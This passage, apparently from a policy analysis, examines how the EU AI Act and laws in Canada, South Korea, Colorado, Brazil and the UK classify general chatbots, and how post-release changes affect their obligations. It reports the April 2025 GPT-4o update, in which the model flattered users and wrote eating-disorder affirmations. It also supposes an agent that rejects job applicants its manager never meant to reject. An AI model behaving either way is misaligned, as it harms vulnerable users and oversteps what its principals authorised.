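It also appears to give the wrong figure, 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training would have taken only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the 10²³ in the guidelines. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which is free, fails both the computing and language parts of the test, and the paper's legal argument applies better to the largest version, which the company offers only through a service with safety filters.

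The Commission could fix this without a new law, because its guidelines aren't binding. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "generality" to include versatility within one field and then designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model. Amending the Act to let specialised models enter the upper category directly would be more reliable but slower. Neither change would affect a companion chatbot built on a smaller model. Such a model already counts as general-purpose, and it stays outside the upper category because it falls below the compute threshold.

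### The case for counting operations

The threshold is meant to identify models that deserve a closer look, so its defenders do not have to claim that computation measures danger. The recital that explains it, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability.

For that purpose, computation has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, as in the example above. Testing what a model can do requires a model that is at least partly trained, and a poor test may miss an ability. Most companies can also tell immediately that they are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so they don't have to prove that their models are harmless.

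The Act also allows mistakes to be corrected on both sides of the threshold. Providers can rebut the classification of a model above it, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Designation is harder to use because providers above the threshold must report themselves, whereas the Commission has to find out for itself that a smaller model is dangerous. Even above the threshold, it relies on what companies tell it. An open letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

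The threshold is a defensible first filter for cyberattacks and weapons, because dangerous new abilities in these areas will plausibly appear first in models with very large training runs. It is a poor filter for emotional dependence and dangerous advice, which have more to do with the chatbot's manner, the product's design and the people who use it. The Commission could try to designate a smaller model because it has many users, but it would have to show that the model's impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Even then, the new duties would fall on the model's developer, and a separate company that built a companion on the model would still owe its users only the notice under Article 50.

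## How other countries' tier schemes treated chatbots

The European Commission proposed its tiers before ChatGPT existed, and it sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Either fact could explain why so few duties applied to chatbots. Laws elsewhere help to separate the two explanations, because some lawmakers adopted similar schemes after general-purpose chatbots had become popular. These later schemes should be stricter with chatbots if early drafting was the cause, but should treat them much as the EU did if the cause was sorting by purpose.

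### Canada before and after ChatGPT

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, about five months before ChatGPT's release. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, but the first version did not list which systems counted. The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms* reports that industry and civil society found the bill too vague.

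In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a long set of amendments, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) explained in an annex. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who receives a service, at what cost and in what order
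- biometric identification, or the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

This list resembles Annex III and has the same difficulty with a chatbot that people can use for anything. Mondaq's *Bill C-27* notes that chatbots like ChatGPT might not have counted as high-impact. The amendments therefore added a second category, the "general-purpose system", one designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, including some its developers had not thought of.

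Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures against that harm and test whether the measures worked. A qualified outside party would also have had to assess the company's compliance. Whoever ran the system would have had to keep looking for risks and report serious incidents. The department reasoned that safeguards against expected problems were not enough, because users are "not only expected, but encouraged" to find new uses for these systems.

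The Canadian category covered finished systems and had no compute threshold, unlike the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Later regulations could have set different requirements for different types of system. A general chatbot built on a model below the EU's threshold would still have needed testing and incident reports in Canada.

A companion chatbot might have escaped these duties. Its maker could have argued that it designed the product for one purpose, companionship, which is not among the seven classes. The argument would have been weaker for a companion that also helps with homework and travel plans. If the argument had succeeded, the company would only have had to give users a notice, which the amendments required for any AI system that people might mistake for a human.

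The class for health care would have covered some conversations, and the department gave the example of systems that offer health advice directly to people over the internet. If such a system caused death or bodily harm, its operator would have had to stop running it until it was appropriately modified. The same would have applied if only luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm. But a general chatbot that answers a medical question is not necessarily intended for health care, so whether this rule applied to it would have depended on the provider's stated purpose, much as in the EU.

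Parliament never passed AIDA. Canada's current proposal, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), takes a different approach. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* names "AI chatbot services" as a kind of regulated service, alongside social media. Their providers would have to:

- design the service to be safer for children
- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as content that induces a child to self-harm
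- reduce the risk that the chatbot itself behaves harmfully
- take emergency measures when a user is in crisis
- publish a plan explaining how they meet these duties

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that chatbots could not pose as humans. These duties do not depend on the provider's stated purpose for the chatbot, so a provider could not avoid them by describing a companion app as entertainment. An app with few users could still fall outside the law. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16*, officials said the law would apply to services with enough users in Canada, though the government could add smaller ones that spread harm.

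The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes. Much of the bill's effect will also depend on future regulations, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to them.

### South Korea's category for generative AI

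South Korean lawmakers had seen a chatbot fail in public before ChatGPT was released. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* recounts that a Korean chatbot called iLuda used abusive language in 2021, and its makers suspended it soon after launch. Legislators approved the country's AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026), and it has applied since 22 January 2026.

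Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader rules on governance. The law firm Shin & Kim describes high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in specific areas such as recruitment and loan screening.

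South Korea's law treats a general chatbot as generative AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the requirements for generative AI concern transparency. In practice, this is close to the EU's disclosure tier. A bank that used the chatbot to screen loan applicants would be offering high-impact AI, while an app that used it to keep teenagers company would ordinarily remain in the generative category. As in the EU, the safety duties for frontier models would not apply if the app ran on a less advanced model.

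South Korea's government has not moved chatbots to a different tier since. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the science ministry would finalise the detailed rules largely as drafted. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

South Korea's lawmakers had seen both ChatGPT and a domestic chatbot scandal, yet they still attached the heavier duties for applications to uses such as recruitment. This is strong evidence that seeing ChatGPT first was not enough to make lawmakers impose those duties on chatbots. However, they may have just wanted light rules. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the law as combining the promotion of the AI industry with "baseline obligations" for safety and transparency. A government with that aim might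 have chosen a notice for chatbots under any classification system.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI act on 17 May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says legislators modelled the act on the EU's graded approach but defined risk more narrowly. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the main fields for these decisions as education, employment, financial services, health care, housing and insurance.

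This test suits a program that ranks tenants, but it excludes most uses of a general chatbot, because a conversation does not usually decide whether someone gets a job or a home. A chatbot that encouraged a suicidal user would not have made a consequential decision in this sense, however serious the result. If a landlord had used the same chatbot to choose between rental applicants, it would have been a high-risk system.

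The exclusion follows from the harm Colorado wanted to prevent. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated systems. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies also had to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Those assessments might have shown that a chatbot rated applicants unfairly, but they were poorly suited to showing whether it made lonely people dependent on it.

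None of this took effect. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to apply, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. He had signed the original act "with reservations", warning that it was complex to comply with and might contribute to a patchwork of state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

Colorado's new law drops the high-risk label, the duty of care and the annual assessments. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), it covers automated tools that process personal data, produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and "materially influence" consequential decisions. Companies must still disclose their use of these tools and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado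 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

Colorado dropped its upper tier but continued to sort systems by use. Polis cited cost and inconsistent state laws as his reasons. The replacement does not change how the law treats ordinary chatbots. Some other American states have passed separate laws on companion chatbots.

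### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Bill 2338, proposed by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, would classify AI systems by risk and could eventually provide another test of this approach. The OECD's *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026) dates its introduction to May 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, report that a Senate committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024. The full Senate passed it five days later.

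The bill has since been stuck in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president had agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but it did not happen, and TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported in August that there was no new date. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* notes that the Chamber may substantially change the criteria for classifying risk, in which case the bill must return to the Senate. The duties of a general chatbot in Brazil are therefore still undecided, and the bill isn't yet evidence for either explanation.

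### The United Kingdom without tiers

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It relies mainly on existing regulators, each of which applies the laws it already enforces. This approach has no tiers to misclassify a chatbot into, but a chatbot can still fall outside a regulator's powers.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to each user separately, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm CMS names the companion app Replika as a chatbot that may fall outside the Act.

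Suppose a company offers two versions of a chatbot, identical except that one can search the web. Both give a suicidal teenager the same dangerous reply, using only what the model learned in training. The version with web search can come under the Act as a search service, while the other can fall outside it, even though the replies are equally dangerous.

In 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, xAI's chatbot, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). This gap in the law could affect many children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship.

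The Online Safety Act has this gap even though the people behind it tried to avoid rules that would date quickly. Jeremy Wright was the minister in charge when the government first set out its plans in 2019. In November 2026, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that a list of dos and don'ts would be "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it", according to the uncorrected transcript. The drafters instead chose a duty of care, which requires companies to look for risks on their own services and reduce them.

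A duty of care can adapt to new harms, but only on services the law covers. The Act defined those services by what the internet offered before chatbots became mainstream, and its definitions became outdated much as Wright had feared a list of rules would. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the duty of care, told the same committee that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions. An open-ended duty may therefore do less in practice than its wording allows.

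The government is extending the Act. In March 2026 two ministers acknowledged the Act's "uneven application" to generative AI and proposed a power to bring services it doesn't cover under it (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Parliament granted the power in April. On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use it, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Providers would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content, and Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

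The extension has critics. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*, thinks the Act is already too prescriptive. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports concern about giving ministers such wide powers to amend it.

It would also leave some harms uncovered. Illegal content includes material that encourages suicide, so the new duties could apply to the most serious conversations. But a chatbot can make someone emotionally dependent without producing any illegal content.

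### Early drafting or sorting by use

| Scheme | Timing | What brings heavier duties | A general chatbot's position | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed before ChatGPT | Mainly a listed use | Disclosure tier | Lawmakers added duties for models |
| Canada's AIDA | Proposed before ChatGPT, amended after | A listed use or, from 2023, a general-purpose design | Unclear at first, then in its own category | Parliament never passed it |
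| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed after ChatGPT | For applications, high-impact use | Transparency duties | No change of category |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Passed after ChatGPT | A role in consequential decisions | Outside the high-risk category | A narrower law replaced it |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Introduced after ChatGPT | Risk criteria that may still change | Open | The lower house has not voted |
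| UK Online Safety Act (no tiers) | Designed before chatbots became mainstream | The type of service | Depends on the chatbot's features | Ministers gained a power to extend it |

South Korea and Colorado legislated after ChatGPT's release and still gave general chatbots only light duties, so early drafting cannot fully explain this treatment. Among applications, both laws put the heavier duties on systems that affect decisions about people. Chatbots do their most worrying harm in other ways, so such schemes will tend to miss that harm no matter when legislators write them.

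Timing still mattered, since Canada's government added its general-purpose category only after ChatGPT had become popular. To do so, it had to look beyond its list of uses. The British gap arose without any tiers, but early drafting probably explains much of it too. The British case suggests that the problem extends beyond sorting by intended purpose. A law that defines its scope by any fixed feature can miss a product that causes similar harm without that feature.

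The comparison covers only a few laws, and they are not independent. Colorado's legislators used the EU's law as a model, and Eichen sees South Korea's act as following the same path, so the similar results may partly reflect imitation. A light duty also doesn't prove that lawmakers overlooked chatbots, since some may have decided that a notice was enough.

Canada's proposed 2023 amendments to AIDA are the best evidence that a law with risk tiers can put substantial duties on general chatbots if it adds a category for systems not built for a particular use. Because AIDA never became law, the amendments do not show whether companies could have predicted the harms of such open-ended products well enough to prevent them, or how much the outside assessments would have cost.

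## What happens when a system or its use changes after release

The AI Act classifies a chatbot mainly by the purpose its provider states, but chatbots keep changing after release. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users' habits change too, and people may come to rely on a chatbot for things its provider never advertised.

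The Act has two main rules for such changes. One applies when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the other when someone gives a lower-tier system a high-risk purpose. Neither applies to a chatbot that keeps its stated purpose but starts to behave differently toward its users.

### Changes to a high-risk system

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The law treats the modified system as new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. A person or company other than the original provider that makes such a change becomes the provider.

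The idea comes from product law. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Commission's guide to product rules defines a modification, roughly, as a change that takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so makes new protective measures necessary. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

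Providers can avoid some new assessments by planning ahead, as makers of medical devices sometimes do. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in its original assessment and documentation. Changes that fall within that description are not substantial modifications. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, because a broad one leaves more room for later updates.

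Schnurr's main example is a shop chain that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human-resources department later uses the program to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the program on the last twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring through a settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these could change who gets an interview. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026.

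A planned update to one system can also cause problems in a different one. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first program's score. The first vendor recalibrates its program, as its plan allows, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though the program itself hasn't changed.

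Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft, among other companies, supported the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a lenient rule. Schnurr's concern is still reasonable, since a provider that wants to avoid a new assessment may leave a known fault unfixed. As a possible safeguard, Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

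### What a ban on high-risk uses achieves

The second rule, in Article 25, would apply to the shop that used its customer-service bot to screen job applicants. The shop would take over the provider's duties, and the original vendor would normally have to help it. The 2026 amendment specified this help in more detail. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

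A vendor that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to provide this help, so a short clause in its terms can save it a lot of work. The clause can also help keep the vendor's own product out of the high-risk tier, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, only if the product's advertising, examples and documentation are consistent with it.

It is not fully clear how far a provider can protect itself by banning high-risk uses. Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle where the ban must appear or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. Article 25 also requires a supplier whose system or model becomes part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the help it will give. This separate duty has no exception for suppliers that ban high-risk uses, so a ban might free a supplier from the other duty to help but not from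 this one.

Companies already rely on such bans. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance practitioners, describes an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company concluded that it was not a high-risk provider because it excluded high-risk uses in its usage policy and limited them by technical means. Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers, also excludes high-risk uses. With advice from a law firm, it concluded that in its usual arrangement it was a distributor, not a provider.

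These cases show how companies classify themselves, but not whether their customers obey the bans on certain uses. A provider that sells access to its system over the internet may be unable to see how thousands of customers use it, and Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the provider about a new purpose. Without technical limits or checks, a ban mostly moves legal responsibility to the customer. An employer that ignores the ban takes on all of a provider's duties but may have no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

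### An assistant in six steps

Suppose that a small company builds a general assistant on the smaller model from the earlier example, which has 70 billion parameters. It advertises the assistant for everyday questions, and all its documents consistently exclude the uses in Annex III. The assistant and its use then change as follows:

| Step | Tier | Who is responsible | New assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
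| 1. The company releases it as a general chatbot | Disclosure | The company | None |
| 2. An update makes it more agreeable | Disclosure | The company | None |
| 3. The company adds memory of past conversations | Disclosure | The company | None |
| 4. Many users treat it as a therapist | Disclosure | The company | None |
| 5. An employer uses it to rank job applicants | High-risk for the employer's version, disclosure for the rest | The employer, as provider of its version | Conformity assessment by the employer |
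| 6. The company lets it act online | Disclosure, unless its actions serve a high-risk purpose | The company, but unclear if the assistant takes on such a purpose by itself | None, unless it becomes high-risk |

If the company's documents presented the assistant as suitable for any purpose, the draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk from the start, and the rule on substantial modification would apply to every later update.

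At the second step, the company trains the model further on users' ratings of its replies. It has no earlier conformity assessment to compare the new version against. Schnurr identifies this missing baseline as the basic difficulty in applying the modification rule to general-purpose systems.

The rules for models probably don't help either. A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. According to Endal and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines presume this if the modification takes at least a third of the computation used to train the original. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the company trains the model on a billion tokens of conversation, it uses far less:

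6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and a smaller modification can count if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making a model more agreeable does not obviously do so. Even if it did count, the company would mostly have to document its own change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

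On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update much like the one in the second step. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

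Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

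None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The only warning came from some expert testers who talked to the model and said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

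The fault became clear once the public was using the new version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

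OpenAI had been watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to get it on 29 April.

Almost none of the Act's rules applied in April 2025. If the present rules had applied, the update would not have changed how the disclosure tier treated ChatGPT. It was as obvious after the update as before that ChatGPT was a machine, and Article 50 sets no standard for flattery.

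If ChatGPT had been classified as high-risk, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the update was a substantial modification. Schnurr lists further training on new human feedback among the changes that can alter a system's risks. But a new assessment might well have approved the update if it had relied on the same tests. Post-market monitoring would have been more useful, since OpenAI found the problem by watching how people used the model.

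The rules for systemic-risk models come closest to covering the GPT-4o update, if GPT-4o counts as one. Under those rules, OpenAI might have had to consider the update's effect on public mental health and report any resulting death. But the Code of Practice describes manipulation as strategic, which does not fit flattery that a company produced by accident. The update probably would not have registered under any tier unless it had seriously injured somebody.

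OpenAI's response can also support an argument against heavier rules, because the company began to withdraw the update within four days, faster than an authority could have ordered a new assessment. It promised to test for sycophancy, treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop a release and announce even subtle changes.

But this flattery was blatant enough that users complained publicly, even though the A/B test had suggested that people liked it. A milder change might have lasted much longer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, so the updates most likely to make users dependent may not be the ones that attract the most complaints.

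### Memory, and users who want a therapist

At the third step, the assistant starts to remember earlier conversations. Data-protection law limits what the company may do with them, but the assistant's tier stays the same. Even a detailed profile of each user would not make the assistant high-risk, because its use is not listed in Annex III.

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may change how it affects people. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. A tester who starts every conversation with no memory would miss this effect, because it depends on what a user has told the chatbot before.

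At the fourth step, the company changes nothing, but many users begin to treat the assistant as a therapist. OpenAI reported a similar shift in May 2025, when it wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Such advice had not been a main focus of its safety work. OpenAI gave no figures, so its statement is evidence that this use grew, but not of how much.

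Kirk and colleagues' survey and OpenAI's October 2025 monitoring each measured emotional use over a single period, so they cannot show a trend either.

A use can also become more important without becoming a larger share of the total. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to roughly 800 million in October. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in October showed signs of possible attachment. If the share had been the same in April, their number would have risen from 750,000 to 1.2 million. This increase would not have required any change in the product, its advertising or individual users' habits.

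The assistant stays in the disclosure tier because its users don't determine its intended purpose. The draft guidelines extend intended purpose to some foreseeable uses, but this matters only if the use is high-risk, and Annex III doesn't list emotional support. If the company advertised the assistant as a treatment for depression, it might count as a medical device, and it would be high-risk if the law required an outside body to assess it. A company that notices its users' new habit therefore has a legal reason not to mention it in its marketing, even if features designed for these conversations would improve them.

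### The employer's case

The fifth step best supports classifying systems by use. An employer has the general assistant produce a ranked shortlist from a job description and a batch of applications. This gives the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The law covers this use without amendment, whether or not anyone predicted in 2021 that employers would use chatbots this way.

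The rule also places the duties on the party that chose the use and knows the job. The many customers who only want recipes can keep using a system that is subject to light duties.

In practice the response may be weaker, because these duties do not begin until December 2027. For high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date, the Act applies only after a significant change in their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that sets up its ranking early enough might therefore keep it outside the rules for years by leaving the design alone, and changing the assistant to fix a bias could bring it under them.

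It is also often unclear whether an employer has changed the purpose. Schnurr describes a company that gives every employee a general assistant. Human resources staff still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. No manager decided to introduce a recruitment system. A university has a similar problem if its teachers use an assistant to write model answers and then grade exams by hand. Treating such uses as a change of purpose would make many organisations providers of high-risk systems, perhaps without their knowing it. Otherwise, an assistant can influence who gets a job without any of the high-risk safeguards.

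The rule applies only if an organisation adopts the new use, so that the law has someone to hold responsible, and the use is on the list. Neither condition holds for the lonely people who treat the assistant as a therapist. The agreeable update also falls outside the rule, because the company changed the assistant's behaviour but not its purpose. The employer's case is therefore a good answer to the claim that a use-based law cannot deal with general-purpose systems, but it does not address the harms that people have reported from ordinary conversations.

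### An assistant that acts

At the sixth step, the company lets the assistant browse websites, fill in forms and send messages. An error that once produced a bad sentence could now lead to a purchase or an email that the user never wanted. The assistant's tier does not change, because the Act does not list acting online as a use.

The assistant could also take on a high-risk purpose without anyone choosing it. Suppose a manager tells it to "sort out the vacancy in the warehouse". It might advertise the job, collect applications and reject half of them before reporting back. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is not well suited to such cases because it was written for someone who deliberately gives a system a new purpose. The manager may not have expected the assistant to reject anyone, and the company had excluded recruitment in its documents.

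According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend the high-risk tier to agentic systems that coordinate a series of linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. On that reading, the assistant would be high-risk while it sorted the applications. It is still unclear whether the company or the employer would have had to assess it, or how either could have done so before the assistant decided what to do.

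### How reliably people and software choose a tier

The rules for change also depend on somebody noticing that a system's tier may have changed and classifying it correctly. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested whether software could classify systems. They had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to belong to one of the four tiers. They then gave a second, smaller model the descriptions and relevant articles of the Act, and asked it to name each system's tier.

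The results include precision, the share of the model's answers for a tier that were right, and recall, the share of that tier's systems that it found. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as the best possible result:

| Tier | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Disclosure | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

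The model was fairly good at recognising the upper tiers but found only 29% of the minimal-risk systems. The figures imply that it put about 145 systems in the disclosure tier, and that roughly 71 of them belonged in other tiers, mostly minimal-risk. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act defining the upper tiers explicitly and the lower ones much less clearly.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The Act does not name a "limited risk" tier, but it specifies which systems have disclosure duties, and it is usually easy to tell whether a system talks to people. The benchmark instead based its disclosure tier on Article 10, which covers data quality for high-risk systems, and described the tier as systems in or near critical fields whose potential for harm is small or manageable. The model may have had more trouble with the benchmark's definition than with the law's. Davvetas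 and colleagues call the test a showcase, and it covered one small model, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. The scores also don't measure whether lawyers would agree with the labels.

People also find the task difficult. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's questions, with definitions and examples. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, 11 practitioners tried an early version while the researchers watched, and another 67 used the final version on their own. Most classified systems from their own work.

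Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether EU product law covers a system and requires an outside body to assess it. In the observed group, only half of those who later answered a survey felt confident about classifying a system with the tool alone. Some had misunderstood the questions about banned practices and considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

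Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications but did not measure how often they happened, so the study cannot show how accurate practitioners are. All the participants worked for one company, and they had more help than someone who has only the text of the Act. They also classified each system only once.

Participants were more confident when a system had a clear purpose. They often struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. A general assistant fits both descriptions as long as its provider keeps updating it.

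## How the tiers themselves can be changed

A general assistant that people use as a therapist stays in the disclosure tier because Annex III does not list emotional support. The AI Act sets out who may change that list and how. In 2026 EU lawmakers revised the Act itself for the first time. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties and banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

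### Who can change what

The Commission can make some changes by delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of a law without new legislation. For anything larger, it must propose a new law to Parliament and the Council. The Commission also has to review regularly whether changes are needed, on dates given on the European Commission's *Article 112* page:

| Change | Procedure | Required review |
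|---|---|---|
| Add, modify or remove a use within Annex III's eight areas | Delegated act | Every year |
| Extend one of the areas or add a ninth | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Add a disclosure duty to Article 50 | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Add a ban to Article 5 | New legislation | Every year |

A delegated act is the much quicker route. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

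Keeping this route narrow is defensible. EU lawmakers may delegate only the power to change "non-essential elements" of a law. Whether a whole area of life, such as employment or policing, needs heavy regulation is a political choice that elected lawmakers should arguably make themselves.

It is unclear whether the Commission can use its power to amend Annex III yet. The annotated *Article 7* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the article takes effect on 2 December 2027, because it is in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But Article 97 gives the Commission the power for five years from August 2024. If the later date is right, lawmakers delayed the power to correct the list when they delayed the high-risk duties. That would make little practical difference, since a newly listed use would have no high-risk duties before December 2027.

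### Whether companionship could be added

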